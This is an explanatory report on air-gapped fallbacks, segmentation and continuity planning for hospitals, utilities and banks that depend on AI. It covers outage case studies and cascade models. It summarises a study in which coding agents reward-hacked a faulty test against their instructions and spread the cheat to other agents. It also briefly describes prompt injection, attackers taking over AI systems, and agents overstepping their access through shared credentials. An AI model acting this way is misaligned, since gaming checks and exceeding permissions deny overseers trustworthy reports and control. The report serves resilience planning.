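# Air-gapped fallbacks and network segmentation for critical institutions that depend on AI

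## What do fallback, air gap and segmentation mean, and where do institutions depend on AI?

Hospitals, utilities, banks, transport operators and public agencies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to run services that people cannot go without for long. An AI system can stop, produce wrong results, fall under an attacker's control or take actions that nobody authorised. Institutions' two main protections are fallbacks and network segmentation. A fallback is a prepared way of delivering a service when its normal system is unavailable or untrusted. Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts what may pass between them, so that problems in one part do not spread to the others. Engineers developed both practices before the present generation of AI to deal with equipment faults, outages and cyberattacks, and most of the evidence about them comes from such events. AI failures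 in critical services are much less well documented.

Melbourne Water, a utility in the Australian state of Victoria, uses an AI program to run the pumps at its Winneke treatment plant. According to the Australian Water Association's *How a major water provider used AI to cut pump-station energy costs*, the program learns from the plant's historical data which pumps, at which speeds, will deliver the required flow for the least electricity. It accounts for the reservoir level and which pumps are available. Staff can switch it to a training mode to try combinations that the plant would not normally use. In ordinary operation, it sends settings to the pumps in real time without human approval. The utility expected the program to cut the pump station's annual energy costs by about 20%.

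If the program crashes, water keeps flowing, presumably at a higher electricity cost, because the plant's local control system has its own rules that let production continue without the AI. These rules also hold the AI within set limits. They are a failsafe, which is a mechanism that moves a process to a safe state, or to a simpler method of control, when something fails. An AI dependency, in the strict sense, is a function that cannot meet its required level of service when an AI system is missing or wrong. The rules mean that Winneke's water supply is not an AI dependency in this sense, and that only the energy saving depends on the program.

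If the AI keeps running but chooses badly, the local rules block any setting outside the limits. A wasteful combination of pumps within those limits could continue until someone checked the power bill closely.

A hijacking is harder because the AI's computer has no connection to the utility's wider network or to the internet. Engineers call this lack of any connection to other networks an air gap. The air gap at Winneke surrounds the AI and the pumps together, because the AI has to reach the pumps to set them. Only the local limits would constrain an intruder who reached that computer in person. An air-gapped fallback meets a stricter standard, sharing no network with the system it replaces. It may be digital, analogue or on paper. A binder of pump settings and a crew able to apply them by hand would qualify.

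### Words for dividing and disconnecting

The pumps, valves and controllers at Winneke are operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. Information technology (IT) is office and business computing, such as email, records and billing. Systems are classified by what they do, largely regardless of how important they are. A hospital's patient records are IT, for example, but its wards cannot go long without them.

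Segmentation usually begins at that line and continues on both sides of it. Operators group systems of similar importance and exposure into zones, each behind one boundary. At some boundaries they install a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.

Physical separation goes further and requires that a network share no active infrastructure with other networks. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, says in *CI Fortify* (2026), its guidance on cutting off vital systems, that an OT network sharing even a switch or a router with the office is not physically separate. Engineers build separation into the network, whereas isolation is the act of disconnecting a system from other networks while it keeps running. The agency treats planned separation as a precondition for physical isolation, because a plant that relies on the office's login server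 or clock may malfunction once it is disconnected.

Quarantine is narrower than isolation because it cuts off only one suspect system or AI agent while everything else keeps running. Shutdown stops a system altogether, whereas an isolated pumping station, for example, still pumps. Shutdown therefore requires a safe state, a condition in which the process can stop without causing harm. Many pumps have a safe state, but a ventilator with a patient attached does not.

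An operator who isolates a plant to keep an attacker out also loses every AI system outside the boundary, even those that still work. The Australian Signals Directorate warned operators in its earlier *CI Fortify* (2025) that staff will probably have to complete by hand any automated process that crosses from the isolated network to its neighbours. This includes AI services in a supplier's cloud or on the corporate network. Winneke's program runs inside the boundary, so it would remain available.

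### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe where a system sits in a plant. Its levels run from machinery at the bottom to business offices at the top. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies used the model in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* to map examples of established and potential uses of AI. The table follows their mapping.

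| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, actuators and other equipment in contact with the physical process | Mostly a source of data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: Local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units, small computers that regulate one process automatically | Lightweight, pre-trained models on some modern controllers, for detecting anomalies, balancing loads or holding a known safe state |
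| 2: Local supervisory | The control software and operator screens for a single process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Systems overseeing a whole site or region, including historians, which store past process data | Forecasts of maintenance needs, and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents that improve office workflows, and analysis of OT and IT data together, for instance to detect threats |

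Predictive models, which turn measurements into a forecast, a category or a risk score, typically work at levels 0 to 3 of this ladder. Large language models, which generate text in reply to a written prompt, typically stay at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The reasons are technical. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can give different outputs, and the models can produce plausible but false information. CISA and its partners concluded that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. AI systems of any kind may also be too slow for a process that needs an answer within a strict time limit.

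The agencies describe what is typical without giving counts, and their account is now a year old. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that plants and grids have since been moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some operators are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee gives no numbers either, and he has an interest in raising the alarm because he runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems. But the Winneke case shows that direct control by a predictive model is already practical at a working utility.

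The ladder also doesn't show where computing happens. It sorts systems by what they do, and an AI component may run somewhere else. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. Such a device appears at the bottom of a plant diagram even though part of it depends on a supplier's data centre, so an operator who drew up an inventory from the diagram alone would miss the dependency.

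### Four ways an AI system can fail

The simplest failure is unavailability, when the system gives no output because a supplier has an outage, a cable is cut or a contract ends. Lee expects a market correction in AI at some point, and asks operators whether they could work manually or with older systems if an AI application disappeared overnight. A fallback addresses this failure directly by supplying the missing service.

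A wrong output is harder to handle, because the system is still running and may appear to work normally. The model may have been trained on poor data, or it may have drifted, losing accuracy as conditions move away from those in its training data, for example after a plant changes its production process. A fallback doesn't help until someone notices the error, and staff may follow bad recommendations for weeks before then. They therefore need a way to detect errors that doesn't depend on the AI. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check outputs against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or against their own senses. They also want operators to know how often a system raises false alarms and how often it misses real faults, and to set thresholds at which control returns to non-AI systems.

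In a takeover, an attacker manipulates the AI's data, model or software to produce wrong results or get around safety measures. One method specific to language models is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model processes. A takeover can look just like drift from the control room, but an attacker may respond to what staff do next and may be able to reach a fallback on the same network, which is the main argument for air-gapping the fallback. Besides restoring service, staff have to isolate the affected systems, remove the intruder and often rebuild from clean copies stored offline.

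An AI agent can take unauthorised actions without any intruder being involved. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, rather than only producing text or predictions, and it uses access the institution has granted. If it deletes records or changes a setting without being asked, the activity looks like a valid account doing permitted things to defences built to stop outsiders. Rebuilding from a clean copy may reinstall the same behaviour. The fitting response is to quarantine the agent, withdraw its access and reverse what it did, which is only possible if someone can tell its actions from everyone else's. CISA and its partners therefore recommend that logs record the AI under an identity distinct from ordinary users and machines, but they say little more about the problem. Their non-exhaustive table of ten AI risks has no separate entry for an agent exceeding its instructions.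 The table is based on expert judgement about what could go wrong in operational technology, not on a count of incidents.

Staff will often not know at first which failure they face. Odd pump settings, for example, might come from model drift or from an intruder. Isolating a whole plant when the model is only badly calibrated creates a great deal of unnecessary manual work, but retraining the model achieves nothing if an attacker controls it.

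### Advice, workflow and direct control

How quickly any of this does damage depends on what stands between the AI's output and its effect. With advisory AI, a person decides whether to act on the output. A water utility's newsletter, *Strides in energy efficiency*, describes a scheduling system whose task is close to that of *Winneke*, except that a human makes the decision. Software from the company Suez, which the newsletter calls an algorithm rather than AI, analyses tank levels, demand and energy prices, and recommends a complete pump and valve schedule every 30 minutes. Control-room staff use it to decide when to fill about 80 reservoirs. If the recommendations stop, the operators can make their own schedule, provided they still know how.

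AI in a workflow passes its output to the next step of a larger process. A risk score might decide the order in which nurses call patients, or a model might sort insurance claims. The AI doesn't move machinery, and a person may well handle each case eventually. But when the model stops, work backs up, and when it makes a mistake, the mistake carries over into later steps.

AI in direct control operates equipment or carries out transactions itself. CISA and its partners urge caution because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them", and they advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop.

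An institution depends on an AI system when it no longer has another way of doing the work, wherever the system falls on this scale. Winneke's AI has direct control, but the plant can pump without it. An advisory tool can be indispensable if the last person who could do the calculation has retired. Autonomy mostly determines how much time people have to catch an error.

### How much AI institutions use

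Adoption surveys measure whether institutions use AI, which is easier to measure than whether they depend on it. Their figures are best read as an upper bound on how many institutions could struggle without AI.

The most recent good figures come from British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators cautioned that the respondents and scope had changed between surveys. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents. The same share used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%,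 or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or expected to do so in the coming year.

So agents in British finance mostly advise or work within fixed rules, and in most firms their sudden loss would probably slow staff down before it stopped a payment. These answers cover only agents, so they exclude older models such as one that screens transactions for fraud. The closest measure of dependency is which AI systems firms class as highly material. Outside suppliers provided 53% of those systems, up from 35% two years earlier, and a firm cannot repair a supplier's system on its own.

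The official figures for American hospitals are older. ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department, reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Uses included billing, scheduling and identifying high-risk outpatients, so much of this AI is part of workflows. ASTP found that small, rural and independent hospitals lagged behind. Most hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias or monitored them after installation, but fewer did so for all or most of their models, and wrong outputs can persist longest in models that nobody monitors. Generative AI, which includes language models, was less common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals used it within health records and another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a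 year. Both sets of figures are probably too low by now.

Utilities are the least well documented of the three sectors. According to the European Union's data portal, data.europa.eu, 20% of enterprises of all kinds used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, and use was relatively high among electricity and other utility companies. For water, the American survey *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* notes that earlier studies had observed energy savings when AI was used to schedule pumps. Melbourne Water sought the same savings at Winneke.

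## How does one AI failure spread to other systems and institutions?

A fault in one AI system can reach other systems and institutions in two basic ways. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. In a cascade, one failure causes another, which causes more. Staff can interrupt a cascade by cutting the link to the next system before it fails, but they can't do this in a common-cause failure because the systems fail together.

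No well-documented cascade across critical institutions appears to have begun with an AI failure. The large disruptions described below began with faulty software, new equipment or overloaded networks, but they show how failures spread through technology that AI also relies on. Laboratory experiments and mathematical models provide some evidence about AI itself, though none of this evidence comes from a working hospital or power company.

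### A shared provider goes down

On July 19, 2024, millions of Windows machines crashed after the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) attributed the outage to an error in a configuration update that CrowdStrike had not detected. CrowdStrike said that day that the outage was not a cyberattack, and the association relayed this to hospitals in *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024).

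Falcon runs deep inside Windows to block malicious software, so an error in it can crash the whole computer. A machine that crashes every time it starts can't easily download a corrected file. Digital Health Insights reports that the outage lasted several hours, and longer for the many systems that needed manual repairs. It also cites loss estimates of $5 billion to $10 billion for Fortune 500 companies and close to $2 billion for health care. The first range is wide, which suggests that these figures are rough.

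Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found disruption to 1,098 digital services across at least 759 American hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. They classed 239 of those services as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to hospital operations and 58 as relevant to research, which leaves 632 in none of these groups. The study is good evidence of how widely one file can cause disruption, but weaker evidence of harm, since a patient-facing service can go down without anyone missing treatment.

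The hospitals' computers each crashed after receiving the same file from CrowdStrike, and the failure didn't spread from one computer to another. Dividing a hospital's network can contain an intruder, but it would have done little to protect machines that all accepted CrowdStrike's updates. Spare computers running CrowdStrike's Falcon software weren't reliable fallbacks either, because they were exposed to the same file.

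A component shared by a main system and its backup can greatly increase the time that both are down. Suppose each system is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%, which is about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's downtime comes from something they share, such as the same security program. That shared cause takes both down 0.1% of the time. The remaining downtime, 0.9% for each system, is still independent and overlaps 0.009 × 0.009 of the time, or 0.0081%. Both systems are then down about 0.11% of the time, or nine and a half hours a year.

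Buying a third system of the same kind would barely help. If all failures were independent, the three would be down together for about half a minute a year. With the shared cause, they would still be down together almost 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, because the third machine receives the faulty file too.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that a tenth of failures are shared. Engineers in older industries can estimate that fraction from long records of equipment failures, but AI has no comparable record yet. The calculation also treats a system as either up or down, so it leaves out systems that keep running but give wrong answers. And a yearly average doesn't show whether the nine and a half hours come as many brief interruptions or one long outage.

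Institutions that rent a language model over the internet are in much the same position as CrowdStrike's customers, although CrowdStrike's faulty file was not an AI model. In the Bank of England's survey, outside suppliers provided more than half of the AI systems that financial firms considered highly material. These services do go down. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* gives figures from Ookla, a company that tracks outages through users' reports. On December 2, 2025, Ookla received roughly 68,000 reports about OpenAI's ChatGPT. The median daily number of ChatGPT reports fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026. Google's Gemini had more disruption over time, with no days of marked disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and seven in the first quarter of 2026. These counts depend on how many people notice and complain, and they don't show how long a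 service was down or whether any essential function stopped with it.

### The November 2026 outages

A run of outages in one week of November 2026 looked to outsiders like a repeat of the CrowdStrike outage. The table follows *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), except for the date of Microsoft's outage, which Microsoft (2026) puts a day later.

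| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft | Email, Teams, the AI assistant Copilot and other workplace tools | A dormant defect in an earlier update |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Departures across the United States | A malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions, which were late | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
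| November 16 | United Airlines | Departures, which were late | A system outage, not explained further |
| November 17 | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue, not explained further |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Scheduled maintenance |

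The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the November 2026 outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The organisations that gave a cause each pointed to a fault of their own, whereas a single file caused all the computer crashes in July 2024. Several of the 2026 faults followed a recent change to software or equipment. Large organisations make such changes all the time, so a few will occasionally go wrong in the same week. A connection could still be found, because some of the explanations give little detail and the FAA had not established the root cause of its failure when it published its account.

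Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* describes a failure that spread widely inside one organisation. A radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas flooded the FAA's telecommunications network with data. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic. The contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. The FAA halted departures for four and three-quarter hours, and airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, not all of them because of the halt.

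AI played an indirect part in one of these outages. Microsoft ruled out AI and agents as a cause of its outage, but Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's to security patches. AI had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to repair them after an alert in October. Some systems did not come back up after the repairs. The AI had done what its users wanted, and the rush to fix the flaws caused the trouble. If many institutions hurry to install the same patch, an error in it could disrupt them all at once, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did.

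### Many institutions make the same error

A shared model can give all its users the same wrong answer while it keeps running, which is harder to notice than a supplier outage. For instance, two banks that screen loan applications with the same model will tend to reject the same people, and neither will see anything odd in its own results. The obvious remedy is to buy from different suppliers.

Using a different AI model as a backup seems to help less than one would hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It used two public collections of answers, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other covering 71 models and 14,042 questions. Among the 71 models, pairs agreed about 60% of the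 time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random from each question's three wrong options. Among the 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. So an institution that uses one company's leading model to check another's gets a less independent second opinion than it might expect. When models graded other models, they overrated those weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer.

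Some of the agreement may arise because certain wrong options are more tempting than others, so even test-takers with nothing in common would choose them more often than chance predicts. Mistakes in an answer key would also make good models appear to err together. Kim and colleagues based their main figure only on questions that both models had missed, so it doesn't measure how often two models go wrong at the same time, which the calculation about backups requires. Their models are also at least a year and a half old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the pattern among accurate models gives no reason to expect those mistakes to be more varied.

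In a simulation from the same study, firms ranked real résumés for a job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the 20th power) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model drawn at random from a set, around 20% got none. All the firms were filling the same job, so some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to it, and good human recruiters would have rejected them too. The simulation still shows that 20 firms with a choice of models make far fewer than 20 independent judgements.

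### One system's output becomes another's input

Institutions often connect AI systems in sequence. A hospital might use a forecast of patient numbers to set its nursing rota, then use the rota to decide how many operations to schedule. If the forecast is wrong, the later steps can work perfectly and still produce a bad plan. Trading programs can form a loop when they react to one another's orders, which is one reason exchanges have the power to halt trading.

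The expected size of a cascade depends on R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. The first failure causes R more on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). This is 5 failures at R = 0.8 and about 1.7 at R = 0.4. Halving R from 0.8 therefore prevents more than four fifths of the additional failures, which is a large part of the argument for dividing networks. If R is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and a cascade can continue until no reachable systems are left.

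The formula gives only an average, and individual cascades vary widely. If further failures occurred at random at R = 0.8, about 45% of incidents would stop at the first system, while a few would grow far beyond the average of five. The formula also leaves out time, so it can't show whether staff have a minute or a week to intervene, and it assumes that R stays constant throughout the cascade.

R almost certainly rose in Microsoft's outage. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the events from the company's preliminary report. In July, Microsoft updated the gateway servers that carry its email traffic, introducing a defect that could exhaust a server's processor and memory under heavy load. Newer machines with more processor cores were affected most, but Microsoft missed the problem because it had concentrated its load tests on weaker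 ones. The defect caused no trouble for more than three months. Then nearly 14% of the gateway capacity went out of service while traffic from Teams moved onto the same servers. Microsoft says that North American demand was also at its peak, and that the servers would have coped with all of this without the defect.

When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next healthy one, which then ran into the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Each failure added to the load on the remaining servers and made the next failure more likely. If half of a group of equal servers fail, each remaining server has to carry twice its normal traffic. Automatic rerouting normally hides a broken server from users, but here it spread the damage. Recovery was slow because the waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. Copilot went down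 along with the email, so customers lost an AI service because of a fault outside the AI.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence on AI agents. Reward hacking, which Vaid calls cheating for short, means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents received programming problems along with tests for their code. One test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Agents were forbidden to tailor their code to the tests and told to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that just returned the test's expected answer.

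Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled any code in the record that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not always stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that read it went on to cheat.

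Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. The other 191 were free to choose. No code was labelled "accepted". When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the 191 rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% (about 57 agents) three rounds later, although some of them may have cheated without an example. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

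The effectiveness of warnings depended heavily on timing. In a separate experiment with teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% cheated if the system had already accepted the cheat.

Cheating also depended heavily on the model. About four fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The cheating also did not always persist, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Every task involved programming with a broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages can't be applied to a bank or a hospital.

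The mechanism that may carry over is an automatic check approving bad work, which other agents then treat as an example. An institution that quarantines a misbehaving agent would be wise to look for its output in shared files as well. Vaid leaves to future research whether deleting that output stops the spread.

### An agent or attacker moves through shared credentials

Vaid's agents each worked in a private copy of the task with five simple tools, so a cheat could spread only through text that another agent read. Agents in real institutions often have wider access because they can log in to other systems with credentials (passwords, keys and digital tokens that prove who a user or program is). Anyone who controls an agent can use any system its credentials give access to, and so can the agent itself if it goes beyond its instructions.

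Suppose a hospital gives a scheduling agent an account that can read patient records, change appointments and send messages. To save time, the hospital has its billing software use the same account. An attacker who takes over the agent then has access to billing without breaking into it. A firewall between the two systems may not help, because it will let through a connection the hospital has approved. R in the cascade formula depends on how many other systems the account can change.

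Sharing an account also makes it more disruptive to stop the agent. The hospital has to cancel the shared credentials, which also stops billing, so staff may hesitate. Giving each agent its own account, with only the permissions its task needs, reduces these problems, but the hospital then has many more accounts to manage.

Failures can also spread between institutions. A supplier that maintains AI systems for 50 water utilities may hold a login for each of them, and an intruder at the supplier could then reach all 50. Attackers have long used stolen logins to move between ordinary computers, but the evidence that AI agents make this worse is weaker and consists largely of warnings. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argues that malicious code could spread through AI infrastructure while the services on it seem to perform well, and that no single company can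 defend against such weaknesses alone. The group advocates more government involvement, and the spread it describes is hypothetical.

### AI and the power grid depend on each other

AI runs in data centres that need large amounts of electricity, and power companies are starting to use AI to run the grid. ARI describes AI and critical sectors in general as interdependent. This interdependence could create a loop in which a power failure stops an AI system that the grid needs, and the loss of that system makes the failure worse.

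Physicists studied loops like this well before current AI systems existed. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009 preprint, published in a journal in 2010) uses the example of power stations and the computers that control them. In the model, every station needs one particular computer, and every computer needs one particular station. Each also has to stay connected to the main body of its own network. The model first removes some stations at random, and the computers that relied on them fail. This cuts other computers off from the main body of their network, so they fail too and take their own stations with them. The process repeats until nothing else fails.

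Coupling makes the two networks much more fragile. A single network with random links holds together as long as each member has more than one link on average, while a coupled pair needs about 2.45 links per member. If members have four links on average, a single network keeps a connected main body until it has lost 75% of its members. When two such networks depend on each other, the formula from Buldyrev and colleagues puts the limit at about 39%. At that point, the share of members still working drops suddenly from nearly a third to practically none. Well-connected hubs help a single network survive random faults, but they become a weakness in a coupled pair because a hub may rely on a partner with few links of its own.

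Real grids are sturdier than this model in some respects. The model has no batteries, generators or operators who can switch to manual control, and each station depends on exactly one computer with no substitute. A follow-up with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also considers networks that only partly depend on each other, which is more realistic. But the model also ignores overload, which makes real grids more fragile than it suggests. Losing a power line pushes more current through the others, much as Microsoft's failed servers pushed traffic onto neighbouring ones.

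At present, data centres mostly depend on the grid rather than the other way round. A data centre can't work without electricity, although batteries and generators usually carry it through a short interruption. Most AI at power companies seems to forecast, recommend or save money, much like the pump program at Winneke, and losing it would probably make the grid more expensive to run before it caused blackouts. That could change if operators move AI into direct control, as Lee says they are beginning to do. Restarting after a blackout would be the hardest test. If the software that coordinates the restart runs in a data centre that has used up its fuel, it would need power from the grid it is supposed to help restart.

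Data centres can also disturb the grid without any fault in their AI. When a large data centre detects a dip in voltage and switches to its own generators, demand on the grid suddenly drops, and grid operators have to cut generation to match. If many data centres have the same protective settings, they may all switch at once, which would be another common-cause failure.

According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), the US government had not designated the data centre industry as critical infrastructure by June 2026, so no federal agency was responsible for studying new risks to it or leading the national response to an attack on it.

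## Which functions need a fallback, and for how long must it last?

No institution can maintain a fallback for every system it runs, so it has to choose. A list of functions is a better guide to that choice than an inventory of systems, because an inventory leaves out what people need from the institution. In January 2023, the FAA's system for sending safety alerts to pilots failed, and about 9,000 flights were late because pilots could not take off without the alerts. PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), a report by the US president's science advisers, argues that the alerts should have had another way to reach pilots. An FAA planner who had listed the function, "get safety alerts to pilots", instead of the system's name would have had reason to look for a second way to send them.

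### From a list of systems to a list of functions

FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), which the US disaster agency wrote for federal departments, gives a method that other institutions could borrow. An agency first lists its major functions, the law that requires each one, and what each one produces. It then works out how long it could defer each function. A function is essential if deferring it past a certain point would seriously damage the agency's mission, even during an emergency. Anything that can wait until the emergency is over is nonessential. An essential function doesn't have to run continuously; a flood warning service, for example, may issue nothing for months but must work when the river rises.

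A hospital might list "read emergency scans within an hour" rather than "imaging AI". A radiologist working without AI could then serve as the fallback, and managers could test whether the fallback meets the one-hour limit.

Operators next need to identify the customers who cannot go without the service. The Australian Signals Directorate calls them critical customers and gives military sites and lifeline services as examples. It tells operators to set a delivery target based on those customers' needs, in units such as megawatts or millions of gallons of water a day. A power company with a normal load of 300 megawatts might find that its hospitals, waterworks and emergency call centre need 40. Its minimum service, the lowest level it has decided it must always deliver, would then be 40 megawatts.

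This works less well for water. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said energy and transport operators can choose which customers to serve when capacity falls, but water systems aren't designed for this. A water utility will probably need a target for its whole network. WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026), a notice from the American water sector's security information centre, names treatment and distribution as functions to sustain.

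A target for critical customers also leaves out everyone else. The power company could meet it while leaving a suburb without power for a month. PCAST proposes a second kind of target, under which no more than X people go without a service for more than Y days, whatever caused the failure. Each sector would have to set X and Y, and a utility could use both kinds of target together.

Once the institution has set a target, it can trace what it needs to meet it. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's July 2026 guidance, operators start with this step, identifying the minimum set of systems and networks that a critical service requires. CISA's version starts with the customers, according to Crowell & Moring's law firm briefing, *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). CISA's order seems more practical, because a water utility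 can't tell which pumps are vital until it knows how much water it has to deliver.

FEMA has the person accountable for a function trace and record the leaders, staff, equipment, data and sites that the function needs. One of its sample entries lists four licensed civil engineers with experience of road and bridge safety, needed at the alternate site within eight hours. A manager can check such an entry against the staff list. The record also covers support work inside the agency, such as keeping computers running, and services from outside partners.

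AI inside a supplier's product is easy to miss. A hospital may buy dictation software without knowing that the supplier sends each recording to a model rented from another company. The hospital should ask its suppliers which features use AI, who provides the model, where it runs, and what the product does when it can't reach the model. FEMA suggests asking outside partners whether they have a continuity plan. That is a weak check for AI because a supplier can have a good plan and still rely on the same model as the hospital's backup.

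Licences can make software depend on an outside server even when it runs on the institution's own machines. TechInformed reports that CISA has asked makers of industrial control systems to identify licence or contract terms, tied to server connections, that could stop operators from practising for an emergency or acting in one. A program that has to check its licence online may not start after staff disconnect it. The surest way to check is to disconnect a test copy from the network and see what still works.

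### Recovery objectives

Planners use three measures of time. The maximum tolerable outage, which FEMA calls maximum tolerable downtime, is the longest a function can be disrupted before the damage to the institution's mission becomes unacceptable. The recovery time objective is the longest information and data can be unavailable before the function suffers, though many planners also apply it to whole systems. The recovery point objective is the point in time before the disruption to which the institution must be able to restore its data, so it determines how much recent work can be lost.

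If a hospital pharmacy can stop dispensing for six hours before patients miss important doses, its maximum tolerable outage is six hours. If staff need two hours to enter paper orders and check stock after the records are restored, the records have to be back within four hours, which is their recovery time objective. If the pharmacy can tolerate losing up to 15 minutes of orders, the hospital has to copy the records at least every 15 minutes.

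A pharmacy that can't count on having its records back in four hours needs a fallback that starts before the six hours are up and lasts until the records return. FEMA sets both a starting deadline and a duration for federal agencies, which must resume essential functions within 12 hours of activating their continuity plans and sustain them for at least 30 days, or until normal operations resume.

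These measures suit a system that has clearly stopped, but an AI system that gives wrong outputs can do damage before anyone notices. *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards agency NIST, notes that institutions have traditionally used impact analysis to decide how quickly systems must be available again, and extends it to cases where someone alters or discloses information. The same reasoning supports a fourth limit for AI, on how long wrong outputs may continue before staff notice. Undetected errors also affect the recovery point, because if a model began to drift three weeks ago, last night's backup contains three weeks of its mistakes.

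### CI Fortify and its planning horizons

CI Fortify, a programme that began in Australia, sets the most ambitious official target for how long a fallback must last. In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate asked operators to develop the ability to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. In April 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security launched its *Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation initiative*, which sets a similar goal. CISA followed on May 5 with a looser target of "weeks to months".

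On July 28, agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint technical guidance that tells operators to consider how they would run in isolation for an extended period, and refers them to their own country's agency for local advice. It also covers how to separate networks and isolate them in stages.

| Guidance | Written for | How long the service must last |
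|---|---|---|
| FEMA, August 2024 | US federal agencies, in any emergency | At least 30 days, or until normal operations resume |
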